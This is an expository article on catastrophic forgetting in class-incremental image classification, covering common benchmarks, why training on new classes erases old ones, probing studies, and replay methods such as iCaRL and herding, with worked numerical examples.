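# Catastrophic forgetting in class-incremental learning and the evaluation of replay methods

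## What does it mean to learn classes in sequence?

Class-incremental learning is the problem of training a classifier on successive batches of new classes so that, after every batch, it can assign an item to any class seen so far. A neural network trained on these batches with nothing to protect its earlier learning loses most of its ability to recognise the earlier classes. Researchers call this large, abrupt loss catastrophic forgetting. The remedy they study most is replay, which mixes examples of old classes into the training on new ones. Nearly all of this work concerns photographs, where the network has to name the thing in the image.

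### A classifier and its ordinary training

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. All the layers but the last turn the image *x* into a shorter list of numbers, φ(*x*), known as the features. The last one, the output layer, holds one weight vector *w* per class and multiplies it with the features to give that class a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

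$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x), \qquad p_k(x) = \frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

The prediction is the class with the highest score. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the classifier in this two-part form in *Class-Incremental Learning*. The division matters because learning new classes can disturb either part.

During training, the program takes a small batch of labelled images, computes the probability the network gives to the correct labels, and adjusts all the weights slightly to raise it. Then it takes the next batch. The program ordinarily shuffles the data first, and De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues point out in *A continual learning survey* (2019) that most research on neural networks has relied on this shuffling. With 100 equally common classes and batches of 128 images, a shuffled batch contains a little over one image per class on average. The batches therefore resemble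 one another, and if an adjustment helps one class at the expense of another, later batches soon correct it.

### The first experiments without shuffling

Psychologists in the 1980s used small neural networks, which they called connectionist networks, to model human memory. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained one on 17 addition problems involving the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on 17 problems involving the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the second. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the first set right.

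McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The people's memory of the first list faded gradually, but the network's collapsed. The network learned both lists without difficulty when it was trained on them together, so the problem was the sequence, not the amount of material. Researchers already knew about interference between old and new learning, but McCloskey and Cohen thought others had described it "as if it were mild and/or readily avoided".

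Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same thing in encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their own input. He presented items in sequence, as in a laboratory test of recognition memory, and the networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, the networks also often became worse at distinguishing items they had trained on from items they had not.

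These were tiny networks, and none of them was a classifier with a growing list of labels. The modern problem adds that list.

### The definition, with a running example

*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) set out the version of class-incremental learning that most later work follows. Its main benchmark was CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs. The dataset has 100 classes, from beavers to tractors, each with 500 training images and 100 test images (Krizhevsky, co-creator of the dataset, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

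To turn CIFAR-100 into a sequence, a researcher puts the 100 classes in random order and cuts the list into ten groups of ten. Each group, with its 5,000 training images, is one task. (Some papers call it a step, phase or session.) The experiment then runs like this:

1. The network trains on the 5,000 images of task 1, usually passing over them many times. The researcher tests it on the 1,000 test images of those ten classes.
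2. The training data of task 1 go away, apart from whatever small sample the rules allow. The output layer gains ten weight vectors, and the network trains on task 2.
3. The researcher now tests it on 2,000 images from all 20 classes, without indicating which task an image belongs to.
4. The cycle repeats until the tenth task, when the test covers 10,000 images and the network must pick one label out of 100.

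Random guessing would score 10% after the first task and 1% after the last, so the problem gets harder as classes are added, even for a network that forgets nothing.

Zhou and colleagues write the tasks as datasets *D*¹, *D*², … with label sets *Y*₁, *Y*₂, … that share no classes. While training on task *b*, the network has access only to *D*ᵇ, and it is then tested on all classes in *Y*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Y*_b. In a related problem, "blurry" class-incremental learning, old classes may reappear in later tasks. In the online version, the network may process each batch only once.

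Splitting CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes is a convention. Rebuffi and colleagues also divided it into batches of 2, 5, 20 and 50 classes. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) includes a second split, with 50 classes in the first task and five in each of the next ten. A large first task gives the network richer features to start from, and most methods in that comparison performed better as a result.

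### Three demands, and why retraining does not count

Rebuffi and colleagues require three things of a class-incremental algorithm. It must be trainable on a stream in which different classes occur at different times. At any point, it must provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far. Its memory and computation must stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly, as the number of classes increases.

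Without the limit on resources, one could solve the problem by keeping every image and retraining on all of them, shuffled together, whenever new classes arrive. That would fully satisfy the other two demands, but the storage and training computation needed would grow with every task. In the running example, retraining from scratch after each task means passing over 5,000 images, then 10,000, and so on up to 50,000. One pass at each of the ten stages adds up to 275,000 images, compared with 50,000 for a learner that trains on each task once. For *T* equal tasks, the ratio is (*T* + 1)/2, which is 25.5 if the 100 classes arrive two at a time.

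"Bounded" is used loosely here. Every new class needs its own weight vector in the output layer, so the network grows a little. Rebuffi and colleagues also let their method keep up to 2,000 training images, 4% of the CIFAR-100 training set. They acknowledge that with truly fixed memory the number of learnable classes is finite, since each class needs at least one weight vector and one stored image. They exclude methods that keep adding large new components to the network for new classes.

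Masana and colleagues give practical reasons for the restriction. A robot may have little storage, the law may forbid a hospital to keep patients' data, and retraining a large model for each update takes money and energy. A robot with little storage can still keep a small buffer of old images, but a hospital that may not keep patient records can't have a buffer at all, which is why Masana and colleagues list "exemplar-free" as a separate, optional property.

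The restriction is artificial on CIFAR-100, since the whole dataset is a 161-megabyte download that would fit on any phone. Researchers impose it to study methods that would matter where datasets are large or data do not remain available. Some studies described as class-incremental do not impose it. In the "class-incremental CIFAR-100" of *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, classes arrive five at a time, but the network trains on all the data so far at every stage. This design tests whether a network gradually loses its capacity to learn, and its scores do not measure forgetting under a memory limit.

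### The datasets that recur

Besides CIFAR-100, four datasets are common, all derived from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. ImageNet-1000 is the 1,000-class set from the 2012 ImageNet recognition challenge. Rebuffi and colleagues split it into ten batches of 100 classes, and Masana and colleagues into 25 tasks of 40. Because a full run takes a long time, both groups also used a subset of 100 classes, now commonly called ImageNet-100. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of smaller images; *New Generation Federated Learning* gives its size as 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images per class. ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) contains 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. It is useful for testing networks that have already trained on ordinary photographs.

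| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Usual input size in pixels | A common split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 | 10 tasks of 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64 | 10 tasks of 20 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | about 130,000 | about 224 × 224 | 10 tasks of 10 |
| ImageNet-1000 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 224 × 224 | 10 tasks of 100 |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | about 24,000 | about 224 × 224 | 10 tasks of 20 |

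Small datasets remain popular. *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism*, for example, tests its method on CIFAR-100 in ten and twenty steps and on Tiny ImageNet in ten. But the same dataset and split can pose two very different problems, depending on what the network receives at test time.

### When the network receives the task as well

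In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with the identity of its task. For example, if a network learns maples in task 2 and oaks in task 7, a task-incremental test gives it a picture of a maple and the task number, 2. The network then only has to choose among the ten classes in that task, so it never has to distinguish the maple from an oak. In a class-incremental test, the network receives only the picture, and oak is one of the possible wrong answers.

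Since each class belongs to exactly one task, the probability of a class *k* from task *t* splits into two factors:

$$p(k \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(k \mid t, x)$$

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes class-incremental learning as combining two problems, inferring which task an image belongs to and choosing a class within that task. Task-incremental learning requires only the choice within the task. Inferring the task is hard because the network has to compare classes that never appeared together in training.

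Knowing the task also makes it possible to give each task its own output layer, or even its own network, and with separate networks there is no forgetting. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) accordingly ranks the task-incremental setting as the easiest of those it compares.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, measured the difference on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten. The table gives their final accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation is a method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the network's outputs instead.

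| Training | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| On each task in turn, no countermeasure | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.6 | 25.6 |
| On all classes at once | 78.8 | 49.8 |

Elastic weight consolidation looks nearly perfect in the column where the task is known and nearly useless in the other. A score is therefore close to meaningless unless the setting is stated. These networks had an advantage because their early layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10, a related dataset, and then frozen. But Masana and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained from scratch, where elastic weight consolidation ended at 56.7% with the task known and 13.1% without it.

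The task-incremental setting is still not trivial. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that researchers have set too low a standard for it. Ten small separate networks, one per task and with the same total size, reached 76.8%, and most of the methods they tested did worse.

### Fine-tuning and joint training

Papers compare all other results with the first and last rows of that table, fine-tuning and joint training. Fine-tuning trains the model on each new task without doing anything to counter forgetting, while joint training uses the data of all classes at once.

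In the class-incremental runs of Masana and colleagues, the fine-tuned network scored 80.7% after the first task, 27.9% after the third, 9.0% after the ninth and 7.9% after the tenth. If a network knew only the newest of *t* equal tasks, its overall accuracy would be its accuracy on that task divided by *t*. Multiplying each of the last three scores by its number of tasks gives about 84%, 81% and 79%, close to the 80.7% the network scored on the first ten classes when they were new. The scores are therefore what one would expect from a network that learns each task normally and retains almost nothing of the earlier ones. Rebuffi and colleagues observed this directly in their own fine-tuned network, which predicted only classes from the last batch after training on it.

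In the experiments of Masana and colleagues, the final accuracy of fine-tuning rises from 7.9% to 10.1% if the program leaves the output weights of the old classes unchanged while training on new ones. That is still very low, but a paper that compares its method with the weaker variant of fine-tuning makes that method look slightly better.

Joint training exceeds the limit on memory and computation, so it serves only as a target for class-incremental methods. The accuracy it reaches depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-100, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 68.6% with a 32-layer network, whereas van de Ven and colleagues reached 49.8% with a much shallower, partly frozen one. A class-incremental method that scores 45% would be close to the second target but far below the first. Fine-tuning scores hardly differ between papers, because a network that recognizes only the last ten of 100 classes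 cannot get more than 10% right.

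## Why does training on new classes erase the old ones?

After fine-tuning on a new task, a network labels every image as one of that task's classes, for three reasons. The output layer learns to give old classes low scores. The features change, so the old classes' output weights no longer fit them. The network also never learns to tell an old class from a similar new one, because it never trains on the two together. A method can fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

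### Old scores only go down

For one training image with correct class *y*, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, *L* = −log *p_y*, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Substituting the softmax formula gives *L* = −*s_y* + log Σ exp(*s_j*). The derivative with respect to the score of any class *k*, and from there to its weight vector, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\right)\phi(x)$$

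where the indicator equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. A training step moves each weight vector against its gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. If the image belongs to a new class, the updates are

$$\Delta w_{old} = -\eta\, p_{old}\, \phi(x), \qquad \Delta w_{new} = +\eta\,(1 - p_{new})\, \phi(x)$$

Since *p_old* is always positive, training on an image *x* of a new class lowers the old class's score on that image. On another image *x′*, the old class's score changes by −η *p_old* φ(*x*)·φ(*x′*). The dot product is rarely negative because many image networks have only non-negative features, so the score usually falls on other images too, in proportion to how much their features overlap with those of *x*.

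In shuffled training, each image of an old class adds η(1 − *p_old*)φ to that class's weights, where η is the learning rate, *p_old* is the probability the network gives the class, and φ is the image's feature vector. These updates come to balance the ones from new images, which lower the old class's score. Fine-tuning has no old images to provide that balance, so the downward updates fade only when the network gives the old classes almost no probability on the new images.

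A small example shows how quickly this can change a label. Suppose a network has been trained to recognize maples and bears, and oaks are now added as a new class. The network has two features, roughly "leafy" and "furry", and its output weights are (2, 0) for maple, (0, 2) for bear and (0, 0) for oak. An oak photo has features (1, 0.5), so the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a learning rate of 1, the update subtracts 0.67 × (1, 0.5) from the maple weights and 0.24 × (1, 0.5) from the bear weights, and adds 0.91 × (1, 0.5) to the oak weights. The table tracks two test photos through this update and a second update on the same oak photo. Each cell lists the scores for maple, bear and oak.

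| | Maple photo, features (1, 0) | Bear photo, features (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 2.00, 0.00 |
| After one update | 1.33, −0.24, 0.91 | −0.33, 1.88, 0.45 |
| After two updates | 0.95, −0.48, 1.54 | −0.53, 1.76, 0.77 |

After two updates, the network classifies the maple as an oak. It still classifies the bear correctly for now, because the bear's features overlap less with the oak's than the maple's do.

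The changes to the three weight vectors add up to zero, so the new class gains exactly what the old ones lose. In a real task with ten new classes, those classes also push one another down, but training on each class's own images pushes it back up. The result is recency bias, the tendency to predict classes from the latest task. Forgetting may be so abrupt because the push is proportional to *p_old*, which tends to be largest at the start of a task, when the new weight vectors are still untrained. In the example, the factor on the maple weights falls from 0.67 to 0.39 between the first update and the second.

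*Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects in a pretrained network that learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, seeing each image once. The output weights of the first class shrank with every new task. During the fifth task, which introduced trucks, the network's accuracy on cars from the first task fell from 95% to about zero, and it labelled 99% of them as trucks. But when the researchers ignored the output layer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features, the same network still got 97% of the cars right. In this case, the output layer accounts for nearly all of the collapse on cars.

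Masana and colleagues stop the downward push by computing the softmax over the current task's classes only, so that *p_old* never enters the loss and the old weight vectors get no gradient. *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) calls this the "labels trick" and reports that it often improves methods that store no old images. But protecting the old output weights does little if the layers below them keep changing. For plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the trick raised final accuracy by only about two points.

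### Features that no longer fit

The score of an old class is *w_old*·φ(*x*), where *w_old* is the class's weight vector and φ(*x*) is the image's features, so the score changes whenever φ changes, even if *w_old* stays fixed. Rebuffi and colleagues call the weight vectors "decoupled" from the features, meaning that every *w* must change to match whenever φ does. Training without old images doesn't make that matching change for the old classes.

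Accuracy can therefore drop even when the network has lost no information. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. Shuffling the order of the features before they reach the output layer makes accuracy collapse, yet the features still hold the same information. To test whether information has been lost, researchers use a linear probe. They freeze the network after the later tasks, train a new output layer on an old task's original data, and measure its accuracy on that task.

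Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran an early version of this experiment on CIFAR-10, split into two tasks of five classes, with a probe that had access to every layer of the network. Davari and colleagues probed only the final features, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. In both studies, the network was given the task each test image came from. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026), a small study by two independent researchers, also used ten-task CIFAR-100, and its network had zero accuracy on the first task by the end of training. The table gives percent accuracy on the first task, using the ResNet results where a study tested several networks.

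| Study | Just after learning it | After the later tasks | With a retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | 77.1 | 59.2 | 75.9 |
| Davari and colleagues | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Trivedi and Melwani | 54.8 | 0.0 | 41.5 |

Trivedi and Melwani conclude that the network keeps the old features and forgets mainly because it can no longer access them. Their contrast between 0% and 41.5% accuracy somewhat overstates the case. The 41.5% comes from a new output layer trained only on the first task's data, which chooses among ten classes and would get 10% right by guessing. The original network's score of 0% suggests that it was choosing among all 100.

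A bigger problem with treating these accuracies as a measure of memory is that a probe can succeed using features the network didn't learn from the old task. Ramasesh and colleagues ran their probe on an untrained network, and it reached 42.0% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Even this control understates how well a probe can do without memory of the old task, because the later tasks also consist of photographs, and training on any photographs produces features that help with others.

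In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 19 tasks of five classes each, drawn from a subset of ImageNet. They then added the missing control, a second network trained on the same sequence with one task left out. Right after the first network learned that task, a probe on it beat a probe on the control by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the task. After all 19 tasks, the lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Almost everything the probe could still find could therefore also be learned from the other tasks.

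Hess and colleagues therefore measure forgetting relative to what the task added:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{now}}}{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *a* is the accuracy of the probe before the task, right after it, and now. Suppose a probe scores 70% before a task, 84% after it and 71% a few tasks later. The features have lost 13 of the 14 points they gained, or 93%, even though a 13-point drop is small compared with the collapse at the output layer. By this measure, features are forgotten about as badly as outputs, except in the first few tasks, where the network learns general features that later tasks keep refreshing. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the probing on CIFAR-100 and got the same result, with probe accuracy on the fifth task soon falling back to its level before that task.

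The two sets of results are compatible because general features survive, and a retrained output layer can make good use of them, while most of what was specific to the old classes disappears within a few tasks. Retraining that layer also requires labelled images of the old classes, which a class-incremental learner lacks unless it has stored some.

### Where the old classes go

More recent work tracks how the features of old classes drift. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes "shallow" forgetting, measured at the output layer, from "deep" forgetting, measured with a probe. The gap between them is wide when one output layer covers all classes, as in class-incremental learning, and much narrower when each task has its own. This would be expected from the gradient argument, because with separate output layers, training on new classes cannot lower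 the scores of old ones.

They also tracked the average features of each old class on CIFAR-100 without replay. The averages of the current classes span the directions in feature space that the network uses to tell those classes apart. Shortly after a new task begins, the old classes' averages have almost no component left in these directions, and by this measure they look just like classes the network has never seen. Some signal remains in directions the current task does not use, but it also decays if training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. In their analysis, which assumes that training has converged, this remaining signal shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ) per update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, values from one of their experiments, about 37% would remain after 100,000 updates.

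Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, examined individual visual patterns within the features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the features as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recurring pattern. After the network trained on later tasks, many of the patterns that had been active for an old task became inactive. A linear map from the new features to the old ones restored a large part of them. On a ten-task version of Tiny ImageNet, however, more patterns became inactive as tasks accumulated, and for most methods the map recovered slightly fewer. The researchers had to fit the map on images of the old task, so it measures what old data could restore, which is more than the network can use unaided. Their tests were also task-incremental.

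### Which layers change most

Forgetting is concentrated in the layers near the output. Ramasesh and colleagues showed this in three ways on their two-task CIFAR-10 problem. They compared each layer's activity before and after the second task and found that it barely changed near the input but changed a great deal near the output. When they froze the lowest layers during the second task, the network learned that task about as well as it did without freezing. When they reset the top layers to their values from the end of the first task, much of the lost accuracy came back, whereas resetting the bottom layers helped far less.

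Davari and colleagues repeated this setup with a probe on each block of a ResNet. The last column lists similarity scores from Ramasesh and colleagues, where 1 means a block's activity is unchanged apart from rotation and scale.

| Block, from input to output | Probe accuracy before task 2 (%) | After task 2 (%) | Change (points) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5 | 64.6 | +1.1 | 0.97 |
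| 1 | 68.2 | 69.5 | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6 | 76.5 | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1 | 79.0 | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 85.8 | 80.1 | −5.7 | 0.22 |

The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. Activity in block 4 changed drastically, but the probe's accuracy there fell by only about one point. Features can change a great deal and keep most of their useful information, yet no longer fit the old output weights.

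The pattern holds over longer sequences. Trivedi and Melwani found that after ten tasks, the first three of four blocks had lost essentially nothing by this test, while the fourth block's score had dropped from 61.6% to 46.8%. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) probed nine layers before and after 49 further tasks. Forgetting in each layer was roughly proportional to the size of its largest feature vector, which grew about linearly with depth. The usual explanation is that early layers detect features such as edges and textures, which every task needs, while later layers encode whatever separates the current classes.

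### Classes never trained together

A network could fail on old classes even if its old output weights and features didn't change. Suppose task 2 contains maples and bears, and task 7 contains oaks and bicycles. Leafiness is enough to separate the classes within each task, so neither task requires the network to learn leaf shape, which separates maples from oaks. Masana and colleagues call this inter-task confusion. They note that it affects every layer, since the features themselves may lack the information needed to distinguish classes from different tasks.

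The clearest early evidence comes from the confusion matrices of Rebuffi and colleagues. A confusion matrix counts, for each true class, how often the network chose each possible label. They drew one for each of four methods after ten tasks of CIFAR-100:

- The fine-tuned network's predictions all fell in the last task, without a stray count elsewhere, even on a logarithmic scale that makes small counts easier to see.
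- A second network froze its features after the first task and froze each class's output weights once that class's task was over. It leaned the other way, towards the first ten classes.
- Learning without forgetting, which stores no images, still favoured recent classes.
- Their own method, which replays stored images and classifies by average features, spread its correct answers and its errors evenly.

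The frozen network is the most informative of these. The weights it uses to recognise a maple stay fixed after the maples' task, so weight changes cannot explain its errors on old classes. But it learned those weights without any oaks in the training data, so they may respond to oaks as well. The frozen network does not isolate this fault, because its features come from only ten classes and work poorly for the other 90, which probably explains much of its bias toward the first task.

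The experiment by Wang and colleagues is a clearer case. When they classified by average features, which removed the bias of the output layer, the network classified 97% of cars correctly but labelled 63% of trucks as cars. Correcting the output layer had reversed the confusion without removing it. Wang and colleagues argue that a network trained only to separate cars from aeroplanes doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a car from a truck. They also argue that such sudden confusion can't be due to forgetting alone, because forgetting should be gradual. The second argument is weak, because training pushes strongly on the old output weights from the first updates of a task.

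### Similar classes do the most damage

Wang and colleagues' network misclassified cars as trucks and 75% of aeroplanes as ships, rather than spreading its errors evenly over the new classes. Images of aeroplanes and ships often share a plain blue background. One reason is that an update on a new image *x′* changes the score of an old image *x* in proportion to φ(*x*)·φ(*x′*), the dot product of their feature vectors. An old class is therefore forgotten most when its features overlap with those of the new class.

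Ramasesh and colleagues developed this into a simple model of forgetting, in which the features stay frozen during the second task and only the output weights change. If the features of the two tasks do not overlap at all, the old predictions do not change. If the two tasks have the same images and labels, the second task is more training on the first and does no harm. Forgetting must therefore be worst between these extremes, where the features overlap but the labels conflict.

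They tested this by blending. The network first learned to separate two classes, with a third category for other images. The second task then used mixtures of old and new images, with the labels mixed in the same proportion:

$$x = \lambda x_{new} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{old}, \qquad y = \lambda y_{new} + (1-\lambda)\, y_{old}$$

Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values of λ, as the model predicts.

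Forgetting depends on how similar the old and new classes are in the network's representation. In one experiment, a network that had learned only two animals forgot less when the second task was also about animals than when it was about vehicles. In another, the first task contained two animals and two vehicles, and a second task on animals hurt the old animal classes more than the old vehicle classes. Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the difference to what the first task required. The animal-only task did not require the network to distinguish animals from vehicles, so it represented even vehicles as fairly similar to the animals it had learned. The mixed task taught the network to separate the two, so training on new animals interfered less with the vehicle classes. Adding an "other" category of miscellaneous images to the first task reduced forgetting for the same reason.

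Class-incremental learning never includes the harmless case of identical tasks, because a new class always brings a new label. More similarity between an old class and a new one should therefore usually cause more forgetting, and the class order partly determines how similar successive tasks are. But similarity measured before training has limited power to predict forgetting. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) tests one such measure in networks trained with replay: the average score that an old class receives on the new images before training on them starts. This score predicted moderately well which old classes would be forgotten most in the second task, but by the third task on Tiny ImageNet its average rank correlation with forgetting was only 0.25. Measurements of the output-layer gradients throughout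 training predicted forgetting considerably better, presumably because the features, and therefore their overlaps, change during training.

### Why penalising weight changes is not enough

If training overwrites the weights that old classes depend on, an obvious remedy is to make those weights hard to change. Elastic weight consolidation and its relatives add a term to the loss,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{old}\right)^2$$

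where θ_i is a weight of the network, θ_i^old its value after the previous task, and Ω_i an estimate of how much it mattered there. When the network knows the task, this works well. Ramasesh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty mainly stabilises the layers near the output, which are the ones that otherwise change most.

When the network isn't told which task a photo belongs to, the penalty fails almost completely, as van de Ven and colleagues' comparison showed. In the oak example, the strongest possible penalty would hold the features and the maple and bear weights fixed and let only the oak weights learn. After three updates on the same oak photo, the oak weights are about (2.23, 1.11). The maple photo still scores 2.00 for maple, but it now scores 2.23 for oak, so the network mislabels it even though no old weight has moved. The penalty doesn't restrain the oak weights because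 they have no earlier values worth preserving, and the new training data has no maple photos to correct them when they grow too large.

Penalizing changes in the network's outputs works somewhat better than penalizing changes in its weights. Learning without Forgetting trains the network to keep giving new images the old-class scores that it gave them before the task began, which directly opposes the downward push on those scores. In the experiments of Masana and colleagues, methods of this type outperformed weight penalties when no method could store old images. With stored exemplars, weight penalties did better in some of their experiments. One would expect this if weight penalties had mainly lacked a direct comparison between old and new classes, which even a few stored images can provide.

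## How does replay preserve earlier classes?

Replay mixes images of old classes into the training on new ones, which works against all three causes of forgetting. A stored maple photo pushes the maple score back up, lets the maple weights follow the features as they change, and forces the network to separate maples from oaks, because both now appear in the training data. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) calls the benefit of seeing old and new classes together "co-observation" and points out that replay provides this benefit as well as reducing forgetting, so the accuracy gained from replay does not come only from better memory. The buffer holds few old images, and most replay methods are designed to get more out of them.

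### The loss that replay minimises

Ideally, a network learning task *b* would minimise its loss on every task so far. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, state the goal this way. With θ for the network's weights and ℓ for the cross-entropy on one image, it is

$$L_{\text{ideal}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{1}{|D^i|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D^i} \ell(x,y;\theta)$$

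The data for all but the last term are gone. Replay substitutes a single average over the buffer *M*, with a weight α:

$$L_{\text{replay}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D^b|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D^b} \ell(x,y;\theta) \;+\; \alpha\, \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(x,y)\in M} \ell(x,y;\theta)$$

If the buffer held all the old data, this would amount to joint training, as *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) notes. (Strictly, α would also have to equal *b* − 1, because the buffer term stands in for that many tasks.)

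In the tenth task of CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 2,000 images, each of the ten new classes has 500 training images and each of the 90 old ones has about 22. Treating all classes equally would require α = 9. A common recipe fills half of every batch from the buffer, which makes α = 1. Pooling the stored and new images makes α = 2,000/5,000 = 0.4. The table shows how α affects the classification of an image that looks equally typical of one old class and one new class, assuming that the network fits its training data well and no other class is plausible.

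| Mixing | α | Weight of a new class relative to an old one | Probability given to the new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every class | 9 | 1 | 50% |
| Half of each batch from the buffer | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| All images pooled | 0.4 | 22.5 | 96% |

So replay with a small buffer still produces recency bias, though it is milder than with fine-tuning. Setting α to 9 would remove the imbalance from the loss, but each stored image would then count 22.5 times as much as a new one. The network could memorize those 22 maple photos, and once it gives a photo's correct label a probability near 1, the photo's gradient is near zero and replaying it no longer helps preserve the class.

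Replay can help even when the buffer is small enough to risk overfitting. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, stored a single image per class and trained on it repeatedly. This raised accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points on four benchmarks compared with using no buffer. They suggest that the new tasks' data act as a regulariser, which keeps the network from settling on a solution that fits only the stored images. However, their networks were told at test time which task each image came from, so the result doesn't show that one image per class is enough to tell old classes from new ones. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) tested small buffers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Keeping about one experience in 200 led to only slightly more forgetting than keeping half, and the paper names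 overfitting as a possible reason for the difference.

### iCaRL step by step

iCaRL, the 2016 method of Rebuffi and colleagues, combines replay with two other ideas. It has a fixed budget of *K* stored images. When a new task brings the number of classes seen so far to *t*, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Pool the new images with the stored exemplars.
2. Run the network, as it stands before the update, on every image in the pool and record its output for each old class.
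3. Train the network on the pool, with the true labels as targets for the new classes and the recorded outputs as targets for the old ones.
4. Cut each old class's exemplars down to *m* = *K*/*t*.
5. Choose *m* exemplars for each new class.
6. To classify a test image, compare its features with the average features of each class's exemplars and pick the nearest.

With a total of *K* = 2,000 exemplars and ten new classes per task, each class seen so far has 200 exemplars after the first task, 100 after the second and 20 after the tenth.

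Step 3 uses one yes-or-no probability per class, *g_y*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*s_y*(*x*))), in place of the softmax. If *q_y* is the recorded output for old class *y*, the loss on an image with label *y*\* is

$$-\sum_{y\ \text{new}} \Big[\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\log g_y + \mathbb{1}[y\neq y^*]\log(1-g_y)\Big] \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{old}} \Big[q_y \log g_y + (1-q_y)\log(1-g_y)\Big]$$

The sum over old classes is a distillation loss, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, here its own earlier version. Learning without Forgetting also uses distillation, but only on new images. Under this loss, training on a stored maple photo teaches the network not to classify the photo as an oak and to keep its maple output for that photo unchanged. The recorded output replaces the label "maple" as the target.

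Step 5 uses a procedure called herding. Let μ be the average feature vector of all training images of a class. Herding picks exemplars one at a time, each time choosing the image that brings the average of the chosen set closest to μ:

$$p_k = \arg\min_{x} \left\| \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big[\phi(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\phi(p_j)\Big] \right\|$$

Suppose four images have a single feature, with values 1, 2, 4 and 9, so μ = 4. Herding first selects the 4, then the 2, for an average of 3, and then the 9, for an average of 5. The 1 comes last, even though it is closer to μ than the 9 is, because adding it third would leave the average further from μ. Since the resulting list is ranked, Step 4 can shorten it from the end without needing the discarded training data to recompute μ.

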